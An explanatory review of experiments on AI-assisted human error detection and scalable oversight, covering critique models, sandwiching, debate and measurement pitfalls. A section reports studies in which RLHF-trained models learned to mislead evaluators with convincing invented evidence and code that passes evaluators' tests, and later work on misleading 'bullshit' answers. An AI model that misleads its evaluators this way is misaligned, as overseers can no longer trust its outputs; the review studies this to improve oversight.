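# How much AI assistance improves human error detection: the experimental evidence

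## What counts as a gain in finding errors

In AI-assisted error detection, an AI system helps a person check a piece of work, which is often itself AI output, such as a summary, an answer or a program. The assisting AI may write a critique (a comment that points out a supposed flaw), fetch evidence, or simply give its own verdict. Since 2022, researchers have run experiments to measure how many more errors people catch with this help. The size of the measured gain depends a good deal on what the experimenters count and whose score they compare with the assisted person's. Papers call the person checking the work a rater, labeller, judge, contractor or reviewer. Here, "evaluator" covers all of these, and "flaw" means any error or serious omission in the work.

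Much of how AI companies train and test their models depends on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of shaping a language model's behaviour, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. When an evaluator approves a flawed answer, training therefore rewards more answers like it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) lists other methods that use human judgement, including filtering training data. AI raters can do part of this work, but someone then has to check whether their ratings are right.

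### Why unassisted evaluators miss flaws

People make many mistakes even when checking short items. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online checked single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. They could search the web, and they were right 75.1% of the time. People tend to take shortcuts on longer work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), experienced programmers judging whether a program was correct ran 2.4 simple tests on average and avoided large or complicated inputs.

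Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF teaches a model to exploit such habits. They compared the answers of two small language models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long stories, and the other solved programming problems. Thirty-five readers hired through a freelance site had three minutes for each answer about a story. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Nobody knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

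After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. Readers approved 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. With a different reward model, trained on general chat preferences, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, and for programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Wen and colleagues call this the false positive rate because they treat approval as the positive result. It is also the share of wrong answers that people missed, so in the first setting the share that readers caught fell from 59.0% to 34.9%. Reduced effort does not explain the drop, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Its wrong answers about stories contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions, and its wrong programs often passed every test that the evaluator wrote.

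The study has not held up well as evidence about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training process had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model never saw the story, so training could teach the model to sound right but not to be right. Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three settings, also switching to a newer model and making it give its reasons before its answer, and accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% in training. When they withheld the story text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Missing text alone therefore does not explain that pattern, and they did not test which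 of the other changes had removed it. Wen and colleagues replied that cut texts and poorly informed judges are part of realistic supervision. Neither side repeated the human study. People did miss more flaws in the trained models' answers, but it remains in doubt whether a normal training run would produce such answers.

Later work supports the general worry with different evidence. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also increased weasel words, empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested training that rewarded correctness and did not use human approval. People caught 70.0% of the errors in a small model's image descriptions before this training and 60.0% after it. Adding a heavier penalty for mistakes on questions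 that people find hard to check brought the figure to 77.2%. A plausible reason for the drop to 60.0% is that training removes the easy errors first. The model's error rate fell from 47% to 19% on questions with obvious errors, but only from 67% to 43% on questions with elusive ones. Only ten people took part in the human test, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### The basic experiment

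To test whether assistance helps people find flaws, researchers collect items whose flaws they already know. One group of evaluators judges the items without help, and its score is the baseline. Another group judges the same items with assistance. Researchers should assign evaluators to the groups at random; otherwise a difference in scores may come from the evaluators rather than the assistance. Shi and colleagues, for instance, call their comparisons of assisted and unassisted evaluators observational and claim no causal effect. Nobody should judge the same item twice, because people get better at a question they have already worked through.

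The test set must contain sound items as well as flawed ones, and the score must count answers on both. Pang and colleagues computed their detection rates on flawed descriptions alone, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100%.

Experimenters must also choose whether to score individuals or groups. Jain and colleagues collected about five and a half ratings per sentence. Using the majority verdict instead of individual ones raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, with no AI involved. An experimenter who compared assisted groups with unassisted individuals would wrongly attribute the effect of voting to the AI.

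### Where the answer key comes from

The scores are only as accurate as the answer key, the record of which items are flawed and how. The easiest way to make a key is to plant flaws in sound work, because the experimenter then knows where they are. But planted flaws may be easier to spot than the mistakes models make on their own, or different in kind, and an AI trained on planted flaws may be good at finding only that kind. The work may also contain natural flaws, the author's own mistakes, that the key omits. An evaluator who correctly reports one of these is scored as raising a false alarm.

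Using natural flaws from the start makes the test more realistic, but someone has to find them. Automatic tests can find some of the flaws in programs. Other material usually requires experts, who are slow, expensive and fallible. The flaws they miss are left out of the answer key and are likely to be the hard ones, so the evaluators' measured detection rate is too high. An incomplete key can also understate the benefit of assistance, because a critique that leads an evaluator to a real flaw the experts missed lowers the measured score.

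*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of long solutions, some sound and some flawed, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and a mix of law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Experts confirmed the sound solutions and, for most of the flawed ones, marked or described the error. The datasets include both natural and deliberate errors. The medical errors are natural ones that a model made on questions chosen for their difficulty, and experts judged only 222 of the 319 medical items clear enough to use. For the science set, experts deliberately wrote 191 flawed solutions to graduate-level questions, to accompany 191 correct ones. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may differ from those of a model that is trying to deceive.

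Recchia and colleagues also score whether evaluators say that a solution is flawed separately from whether they say what the flaw is. The two scores can differ widely. Part of the programming set consists of arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best AI model tested identified the real problem in 40.1% of these, and the human experts in 26.4%. If an experiment records only "flawed" or "sound", an evaluator who rejects a bad answer because of an imaginary error gets full credit.

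Experts are also an inconsistent standard. On the flawed medical solutions, one clinician working alone named the marked error 34.4% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the best model. A lone clinician may miss that many errors, and clinicians may also disagree about what the error is. Agreement among the experts varied considerably between the datasets.

Researchers often settle disagreement by vote. Wen and colleagues did this for the answer key to their story questions, using three to five readers with no time limit. Voting removes individual slips, but a mistake that most voters share enters the key as the correct answer, and an AI that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. In the mixed set of FindTheFlaws, a sentence counts only if a majority of the experts gave it the same label. This makes the key cleaner but removes the contested cases, where evaluators would do worst.

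Even random errors in the answer key shrink the measured gain. Shi and colleagues set a reasonable standard, accepting a dataset only if at least 90% of its labels were correct. Suppose that exactly 10% of the labels in a two-way judgment are wrong, independently of the evaluators' own mistakes. A perfect evaluator then scores 90%, and a true gain of 10 percentage points is measured as 8. If the wrong labels instead coincide with the AI's mistakes, evaluators are marked correct for repeating those mistakes, which inflates the measured gain.

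### The measures, with a worked example

Four measures recur in these experiments:

- detection rate (many papers say recall) = flaws caught ÷ all flaws
- false alarm rate = sound items wrongly flagged ÷ all sound items
- precision = flaws caught ÷ all items flagged
- accuracy = (flaws caught + sound items passed) ÷ all items

In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 40 are flawed and 60 are sound. Unassisted evaluators catch 12 flaws and wrongly flag 3 sound answers. Evaluators assisted by an AI catch 20 and wrongly flag 9. The same AI, working without a person, catches 26 and wrongly flags 15.

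| | Unassisted | Assisted | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught, of 40 | 12 | 20 | 26 |
| Sound answers wrongly flagged, of 60 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Detection rate | 30% | 50% | 65% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Precision | 80% | 69% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 69% | 71% | 71% |

If assistance raises the number of flaws caught from 12 to 20 of 40, the relative gain is 67% (8 ÷ 12), while the detection rate rises from 30% to 50%, a gain of 20 percentage points. Both figures are correct, but the relative gain depends heavily on the baseline. If the unassisted evaluators had already caught 30 flaws, the same 8 extra would be a relative gain of only 27%. Researchers do not always specify which figure they are reporting. The summary of the study by Wen and colleagues gives the rise in misses from 41.0% to 65.1% as "24.1%", which is the difference in percentage points; the relative rise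 is 59%. The often-quoted result of the 2022 critique experiment, that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries (as Recchia and colleagues put it), is a relative gain.

Assistance raises accuracy only slightly. Out of 100 answers, the unassisted evaluators judge 69 correctly (12 flawed and 57 sound), and the assisted evaluators judge 71 correctly (20 flawed and 51 sound). An evaluator who flagged nothing would score 60%. The assisted group catches eight more flaws but raises six more false alarms, and accuracy counts a missed flaw and a false alarm equally. Where missing a flaw is far worse than rechecking a sound answer, the two-point gain greatly understates the improvement.

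The evaluators may have caught more errors only because they became more suspicious, not because they got better at telling flawed work from sound. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. It uses the detection rate H, the false alarm rate F, and the function Z, which converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of item apart, is d′ = Z(H) − Z(F). The criterion, c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)], is how much evidence a person requires before flagging an item. In the example, d′ is 1.12 without assistance and 1.04 with it, while the criterion drops from 1.08 to 0.52. Sensitivity therefore did not improve, and the whole gain in detection comes from flagging items on less evidence.

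In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 participants decide whether a set of words contained a given theme. Some of them saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but participants who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say yes. The task did not involve searching for flaws. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes a similar point about AI evaluators, arguing that a single accuracy score cannot show whether an evaluator is better at telling flawed work from sound work or just more inclined to report flaws.

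Precision and accuracy also depend on the proportion of flawed items. Suppose the same three parties, with the same detection and false alarm rates, judge 1,000 answers of which only 40 are flawed. The unassisted evaluators catch 12 flawed answers and wrongly flag 48 sound ones, while the assisted evaluators catch 20 and wrongly flag 144. Accuracy falls with assistance, from 92.4% to 83.6%, and the AI alone gets 74.6%. Experimenters often make a third or a half of their items flawed, to have enough flaws to count, so neither precision nor accuracy carries over directly to settings where flaws are rare.

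Some papers report F1, the harmonic mean of detection rate and precision. Its value depends on which class the researchers treat as the target. In the 100-answer example, the same verdicts from unassisted evaluators give an F1 of 44% for finding flawed answers and 79% for finding sound ones. FindTheFlaws treats sound solutions as the target, so its F1 can be high even when evaluators miss many flaws.

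### Two comparisons

Comparing assisted with unassisted evaluators shows whether the assistance helps the evaluator. In the 100-answer example, assisted evaluators find 8 more flaws and are 2 points more accurate, so an organisation that will employ evaluators anyway has a reason to give them the tool.

Comparing assisted evaluators with the AI alone shows whether the person adds anything. Here both are 71% accurate, but the AI alone catches 6 more flaws and raises 6 more false alarms. On these numbers, anyone who considers misses worse than false alarms would do better to use the AI alone. Researchers speak of complementarity only when the human and AI together beat either one alone, which is harder than beating the unassisted human. In the fact-checking task of Jain and colleagues, the majority verdict of unassisted people was right 80.6% of the time and the AI alone 87.7%, so assistance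 could have raised human accuracy by seven points without beating the AI.

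## 2022: AI critiques help people find flaws in summaries

Research on AI critiques as an aid to human evaluators largely goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, which OpenAI published in June 2022. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model to point out flaws in summaries and measured how many more flaws people reported when they could read its critiques. They compared assisted evaluators with unassisted ones but did not score the AI alone on the same task, so the experiment could not test for complementarity.

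### How the experiment worked

The summaries were short answers to questions about one aspect of a text, such as a character in a story. OpenAI's contractors wrote more than 6,000 of these questions, with answers, about short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They also critiqued model-written summaries and judged whether model-written critiques were valid. Saunders and colleagues then trained one model to imitate all of this work, so the same model wrote summaries and criticised them.

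The experiment used passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words) because the researchers expected AI critiques to make more difference on longer texts. Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote an honest one and a misleading one with a planted flaw meant to be serious but hard to spot. Six evaluators who had not seen the passage before worked on each question, two per summary, one with AI critiques and one without.

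Evaluators listed as many flaws as they could find. They had no time limit and read only as much of the passage as they needed. They sorted the flaws into missing information, wrong information, poor writing and other problems, and marked each one as minor, medium, major or critical, with each level meant to be about twice as serious as the one before. They also rated the whole summary from 1 to 7.

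Assisted evaluators saw up to eight critiques from the model, with duplicates removed. The critiques appeared in order of "helpfulness score", highest first. This score was the model's estimate of the probability that a person would call the critique valid and helpful. Evaluators could see the scores, and they could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it.

One of the passages described the duties of Azerbaijan's interior ministry. In the misleading summary, the contractor had changed "the police service" to "the judges", which made the ministry appear to have authority over judges. The unassisted evaluator complained about two omissions but missed this error. The assisted evaluator adopted a model-written critique that pointed out the error.

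### What the evaluators found

Evaluators found the planted flaw 27% of the time without assistance and 45% of the time with it. The contractors who had written the misleading summaries checked the evaluators' lists for the planted flaw and judged whether the other critiques were valid. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with assistance, while the share judged valid stayed about the same, at 73% without assistance and 71% with it.

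Evaluators raised more false alarms with assistance, even though the share of critiques that were invalid stayed about the same. If the shares and the counts cover the same critiques, unassisted evaluators reported about 0.85 flaws per summary, of which 0.23 were invalid, and assisted evaluators reported about 1.35, of which 0.39 were invalid. Assisted evaluators therefore added about one invalid critique for every two extra valid ones. Greater suspicion alone would normally produce a worse result.

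On the model's own summaries, unassisted evaluators reported at least one flaw in 54% of cases and assisted evaluators in 78%. The average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 with assistance. These summaries had no planted flaws and no answer key, so it is unclear how many of the extra complaints were justified.

The largest increase was in minor flaws, though evaluators also reported more major and critical ones. Most of the model's critiques concerned missing information, which is an easy complaint to make about any summary because it has to leave things out. Reports of wrong information also rose, but less.

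Assisted evaluators edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they adopted. They adopted about as many critiques as unassisted evaluators wrote in total. If they reported about 50% more flaws than the unassisted group, they wrote only about half as many critiques of their own as that group did. Perhaps the model had already named flaws they would have reported anyway, or perhaps they searched less once they had its list.

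In an earlier test, Saunders and colleagues varied the number of critiques. Evaluators reported 0.74 flaws per summary with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight. They took an average of 6.3, 5.8 and 6.3 minutes respectively. Eight critiques increased the number of reported flaws by a little less than twice as much as four did, with no measurable increase in time. Nobody tested more than eight, so we don't know how many critiques evaluators could read before they started to tire.

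The researchers also had the model support its critiques with quotations from the passage or the summary. This did not change the number of flaws evaluators reported, but it saved them a little under a minute. Highlighting the longest stretch of words that a critique shared with the text saved almost as much time.

### How firm the numbers are

Saunders and colleagues report error margins of one standard error on each side, about half the width of the usual 95% interval. For two independent groups, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. For planted flaws, this is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 percentage points. The difference of 18 points is therefore about 2.5 standard errors, above the usual threshold for statistical significance of about two.

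| Measure | Without help | With help | Difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 | 18 ± 7 points | 2.5 |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 | 0.34 ± 0.11 | 3.0 |
| Valid critiques beyond the planted flaw | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 | 0.06 ± 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Flaws reported, four critiques shown | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 1.06 ± 0.07 | 0.32 ± 0.09 | 3.7 |
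| Flaws reported, eight critiques shown | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 1.31 ± 0.08 | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 6.0 |

The gain on planted flaws is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 32 percentage points. Both groups judged the same summaries, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat smaller than this interval implies. A standard error of 5 points suggests that the experiment used roughly 80 to 100 misleading summaries.

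The result became known as "50% more flaws". OpenAI's announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), used that figure for summaries written by the model. Saunders and colleagues also use it for planted flaws, but a rise from 27% to 45% is a relative gain of 67%. Given the error margins, the true relative gain could be anywhere from about 10% to 150%. The increase in valid critiques is 55%, and in the test that varied the number of critiques, the gain was 43% with four and 77% with eight. "About 50%" is a reasonable round figure for these results. For the model's own summaries, however, the figure is the increase in flaws that evaluators reported, and nobody confirmed that they were flaws.

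With critiques, people found 0.24 valid flaws per summary other than the planted one, up from 0.18 without them, a difference well within the noise. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that critiques help people find planted flaws, but much weaker evidence that they help with natural ones.

The result is also harder to interpret because the model had learned to write critiques from the same pool of contractors who later served as evaluators. Saunders and colleagues describe this as using the model to make their contractors more careful. Assisted evaluators were in effect drawing on thousands of critiques by their colleagues, and the experiment did not test giving them a colleague's critiques of the same summary. In a separate test, evaluators called human critiques helpful substantially more often than the model's, so a second human reader might have helped more, at a higher price.

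The gain came from a fairly weak critic on a fairly easy task. OpenAI acknowledges that people understand this kind of summarisation well and need only about ten minutes to check a summary. Critiques therefore had less room to help than they would on a task people struggle with. The result also may not carry over to harder tasks, where evaluators may be unable to tell a valid critique from a plausible but invalid one.

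### Finding flaws and judging quality

Evaluators who supply training data often have to choose the better of two answers, and a longer list of flaws does not necessarily help them choose. Saunders and colleagues first tested critiques on this kind of comparison. They took the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the correct answer and tested whether critiques brought a single evaluator closer to it. Critiques written by people improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, while those written by the model produced small improvements that were within the noise. The researchers abandoned the experiment because it needed much more labelling to show an effect, and turned to flaw-finding, where they expected an effect to be easiest to measure.

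The well-known result therefore comes from the more favourable of two tasks. The model's critiques may still have helped people choose between summaries, since noise in the failed comparison experiment could have hidden a small effect. The success of the human critiques suggests that the method can work if the critiques are good enough. But OpenAI's stated purpose was to improve human feedback for training, and it found no clear gain on the task closest to that purpose.

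Critiques can fail to improve a comparison because almost any summary has flaws. An evaluator who reads valid complaints about both summaries and marks each down by a point has found more flaws but still makes the same choice. To choose better, the evaluator needs to know which flaws are serious. The helpfulness score was not designed to measure how serious a flaw is. In the published samples, a critique correcting the spelling of "principles" scored 0.73, while the critique that caught the false claim about Azerbaijan's judges scored 0.57. When pairs of contractors judged which of two critiques was more helpful, they agreed only about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared summaries.

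Saunders and colleagues randomly chose ten sets of summaries from those in which every assisted evaluator had adopted a critique, and published them with all the evaluators' ratings. Unassisted evaluators rated the honest summary above the misleading one in seven of the ten sets, and assisted evaluators did so in six. The average gap between the two ratings was 1.9 points without assistance and 1.7 with it. Ten sets are far too few to show whether assistance changed the ratings, and choosing only sets with adopted critiques probably lowers the ratings of the honest summaries. The examples do show that evaluators' ratings may not reflect the errors they find. The evaluator who missed the false claim about judges and the one who caught it both gave that summary 5 out of 7. Another misleading summary said that soldiers had taken a girl's mother, when they had taken her father. The assisted evaluator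 marked this as a critical error but gave the summary 7 out of 7, presumably by accident.

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) hired 21 professional translators to check translations from English into German. The translators marked errors in each segment of text and then scored it from 0 to 100. In the assisted condition, a system based on GPT-4 had already marked possible errors, which the translators could delete, change or add to. The average number of marked errors per segment rose from 0.45 without assistance to 1.63 with it, but the system had already marked 1.51. The average score fell from 81.8 to 76.7, and the time per segment fell from 58 to 52 seconds.

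To test translators' attention, Zouhar and colleagues replaced part of some translations with nonsense and made sure that the AI didn't mark it. Translators marked the nonsense in 56% of cases without AI help and 71% with it, perhaps because they spent less effort on the errors that the AI had already marked. But their scores distinguished damaged translations from intact ones less reliably when they had AI help. They gave the intact version the higher score in 76% of cases, compared with 86% without help. With AI help, the average score of the intact versions fell from 79.5 to 75.8, while that of the damaged versions stayed at 52.6.

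The translation study also found that assisted translators agreed more with one another (the correlation between their scores was 0.53 instead of 0.38) and with their own scores from two months earlier. Assisted and unassisted scores ranked the competing translation systems about equally well against an expert standard. Some of the added agreement may come from everyone seeing the same marks, which can also introduce a shared bias. The assisted translators' scores put a GPT-4 translation system first, as did the GPT-4 checker on its own. Zouhar and colleagues treat this as a weakness of their method and suggest using two different models to mark errors.

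### Flaws that the model detected but did not describe

A critic can only help an evaluator with flaws that it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked whether their model could recognise a bad summary without being able to explain what was wrong with it. The model could also score a summary directly by estimating the probability that it contained a flaw. The researchers had the model write two summaries for each question and chose between them in two ways. One method picked the summary with the lower score. In the other, the model criticised both summaries, a person judged how valid and serious the critiques were, and the researchers picked the summary with the less damaging critique.

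Selecting by the direct score gave better summaries. The gap between the methods did not shrink as the models grew, even though larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own work. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the models had relevant knowledge that their critiques did not convey. They also suggest a less worrying explanation for part of the gap, which is that the score may have partly reflected writing styles typical of contractors whose summaries were often criticised. That would help to predict that a summary had a flaw without identifying the flaw.

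Results were mixed on artificial tasks, for which a program could check every answer. The direct score also did better on logic puzzles that required finding values that satisfy a formula, but critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading comprehension questions. Some of this advantage may come from the person or program checking the critiques, because a model could produce a low-confidence critique and the checker would then determine whether it was right.

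In a related test without human evaluators, the model had to tell honest summaries from misleading ones. Saunders and colleagues generated several critiques of each summary and treated a high helpfulness score for the best critique as a sign that the summary was bad. Generating more critiques improved accuracy at first, but accuracy then levelled off below that of the direct score. The researchers suspect that the helpfulness score favoured nit-picking over serious criticism, which would also be a problem for an evaluator comparing two summaries.

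Large models, but not small ones, could also improve their own summaries by using critiques to revise them. Revising with a critique worked better than revising without one only if the researchers first selected the best of several critiques. Writing eight revisions without critiques and keeping the best one worked at least as well, and possibly better. The critiques therefore helped people more than they helped the model that wrote them, which is plausible if the model already had most of the information in them.

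All of these models were trained only to imitate contractors. Saunders and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to produce better critics, and OpenAI used it in 2024 to train CriticGPT, which critiques computer code.

### Later studies with newer models

The closest later work on summaries used newer models to look for natural flaws, but had no control group. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, started from 1,650 summaries that earlier annotators had checked against their source texts. The researchers removed 64 summaries that were almost entirely invented, cleaned up the remaining annotations and counted 1,627 errors. They then had a language model suggest further errors, instructing it to report too many rather than too few, and checked each suggestion themselves. This raised the total by 31%, to 2,131.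 Of 500 summaries that the earlier annotators had passed as correct, 128 contained errors.

These were natural flaws, the kind for which the 2022 evidence is weakest, and experts confirmed them. But nobody checked the same summaries a second time without AI suggestions, so part of the 31% may come from a more careful second reading. The researchers also removed 181 summaries because they could not decide whether a suggested error was real, a decision that evaluators have to make in ordinary work.

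The models were mediocre critics on their own. The best of the four that Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 67% of the errors, and 66% of its reports were correct. The models often reported that a summary had left something out, although they had been told to check only the statements it contained. Saunders and colleagues would have counted many of those reports as valid, so a critic's precision depends partly on what the experimenters count as a flaw. The models also tended to miss statements that were true but absent from the source text. When annotators replaced such statements with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the replacements, so it had apparently relied on its own knowledge instead of checking the source. An evaluator who shares that knowledge is likely to miss the same errors and would get little help from the critic in finding them.

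Saunders and colleagues had proposed training critics of critics, reasoning that a critique may be easier to check than the work it criticises. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Wen and colleagues who studied RLHF, tested the idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. Their 32 participants, all graduates, answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese school, civil service and English examinations, with 64 questions in each test. At the first level, a participant answered a question unaided. At the second, a participant read two other people's answers, compared them and chose an answer. At the third, a participant also read two such comparisons, and so on.

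When all the material came from people, accuracy rose with each level, from 66.3% to 82.5% to 90.6% in mathematics. Each higher level also uses more people's work, so a fairer comparison is with a vote among people at a lower level who together put in about the same effort. In mathematics, a vote among people who had each read two answers reached 86.6%, still clearly below 90.6%. On the other four tests, the advantage over this kind of vote was between zero and 2.6 percentage points, and a single question is worth 1.6 points.

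The team then replaced the human material with output from two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, on harder tests in mathematics and English. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Test and model size | AI's own answers | Person unaided | Person with AI answers | Person with AI critiques as well | Person with critiques of critiques as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 46.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
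| Mathematics, 72 billion | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7 billion | 52.3 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72 billion | 65.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Most of the improvement came from simply seeing the AI's answers. Adding critiques changed accuracy by between −3 and +8 points, and adding critiques of critiques lowered it in three of the four settings. With 64 questions per test, the standard error of each human score is about 6 points, so we can't conclude from the table that any of the higher levels helped. The choice of questions probably also favoured the method. Wen, Lou and colleagues removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, so the model's answers to the remaining questions varied and gave people something to choose between.

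The study measured whether people picked the right answer, not how many flaws they found, so its percentages can't be compared with those from the 2022 experiment. It is closer to the comparison task that Saunders and colleagues gave up, and it provides similarly weak evidence that model-written critiques help people judge answers. When models worked through the same levels without people, higher-order critiques mostly did no better than the models' first answers.

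## From 2022: Non-experts judging with an AI adviser or two AI debaters

The evaluators in the summary experiment could have found every flaw by reading the passage carefully, but people who lack the relevant knowledge may be unable to check an AI's work however long they take. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed studying this problem with a design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which an AI does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get the right answers with help from the AI but not from the experts. Researchers then score those answers using the experts' judgment or an answer key that experts have prepared. If the assisted people come close to the experts, assistance can partly substitute for expertise.

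Most of these studies count correct verdicts, not flaws found. Typically, an evaluator chooses between two answers, knowing that exactly one is right. The score measures how well a person tells flawed work from sound work, and suspicion alone can't raise it, because rejecting one answer means accepting the other. But since the evaluator knows that one answer is wrong, the score doesn't show whether they would notice an error in a single answer that nobody had challenged, or how many false alarms they would raise on sound work. It also doesn't show whether they could say what the flaw is. Guessing scores 50% with two answers and 25% with four, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare.

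### Chatting with an unreliable adviser

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first sandwiching experiment at the AI company Anthropic. (Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors.) Participants chatted with an AI assistant that often made mistakes, and could use it however they liked. Some answered questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects. Others answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story, while the assistant had the full text. Each participant answered 100 four-option questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

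| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people without the model, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Four people with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

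On both tests, people working with the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result and well above unassisted people, which is evidence of complementarity. They still scored below the experts.

Only five people took each test, and Bowman and colleagues dropped one from each group because that person's unassisted score (84% on the exam questions, 89% on reading) was better than the model's. Sandwiching requires evaluators who know less than the AI, but these exclusions also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which people supervising a more capable AI could not do.

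With the model's help, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on the exam questions and from 38% to 75% on reading. When the researchers combined the four participants' answers, weighting them by confidence, the group answer reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 exam questions and 89 reading questions, but only 81% and 88% of these answers were correct. About 16 of the 22 wrong group answers on the exam and 11 of the 14 on reading therefore had maximum confidence, so rechecking only the less confident answers would have missed most of the errors. The formula for combining answers probably contributed to this overconfidence, because it multiplied the participants' probabilities as if they had judged independently, although all four had consulted the same model.

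Participants tested the model in sensible ways. They asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, restarted the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself, and asked for quotations they could look up in the story. However, the gain on the exam questions does not prove that they could catch the model's errors on unfamiliar subjects. They may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest.

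By a rough calculation, this strategy could produce almost exactly the score that Bowman and colleagues measured. Suppose that people know some answers and guess among the four options otherwise. An unassisted score of 57.2% then means that they know 43% of the answers. If they accept the model's answer to the other 57% of questions, and it is right 57.2% of the time, they score 75.6% overall. The model would probably do worse on questions that people can't answer, so people may have done some real checking, but the result doesn't require it.

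In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the original data and a replication, and found a pattern that fits this explanation. On the exam questions, participants were significantly less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Harder questions may have prompted longer conversations, so this doesn't show that questioning the model was harmful. Still, the researchers conclude that people's own knowledge probably contributed to the gain. If so, the gain should shrink as models cover more of what people know.

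A much larger experiment with newer models is consistent with that prediction. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) recruited 650 people online for its main study and used 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants worked with OpenAI's GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did significantly better than people alone but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. Across all subjects, GPT-4o outscored Llama by an average of 25 percentage points when the models worked alone, but by less than 10 when people used them. People sometimes left out details of the question, which hurt the stronger model's performance. They also recognised some of the models' mistakes, which Llama made more often.

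Few studies of this kind directly count misses and false alarms. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 58 people worked on cybersecurity tasks with a language model as adviser. With its help, those looking for phishing raised fewer false alarms, and those looking for network intrusions missed fewer of them.

### Debate when the evaluator can read the text

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and the evaluator decides which is right. The second AI raises objections that a person questioning a single adviser would have to think of alone. The method relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In the first experiments to test this, people wrote the arguments because language models were not yet good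 enough.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer to questions about QuALITY stories. Each argument came with up to three quotations. The researchers then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the story. Some workers saw only the story, some also saw the quotations for both answers, and some saw the arguments as well.

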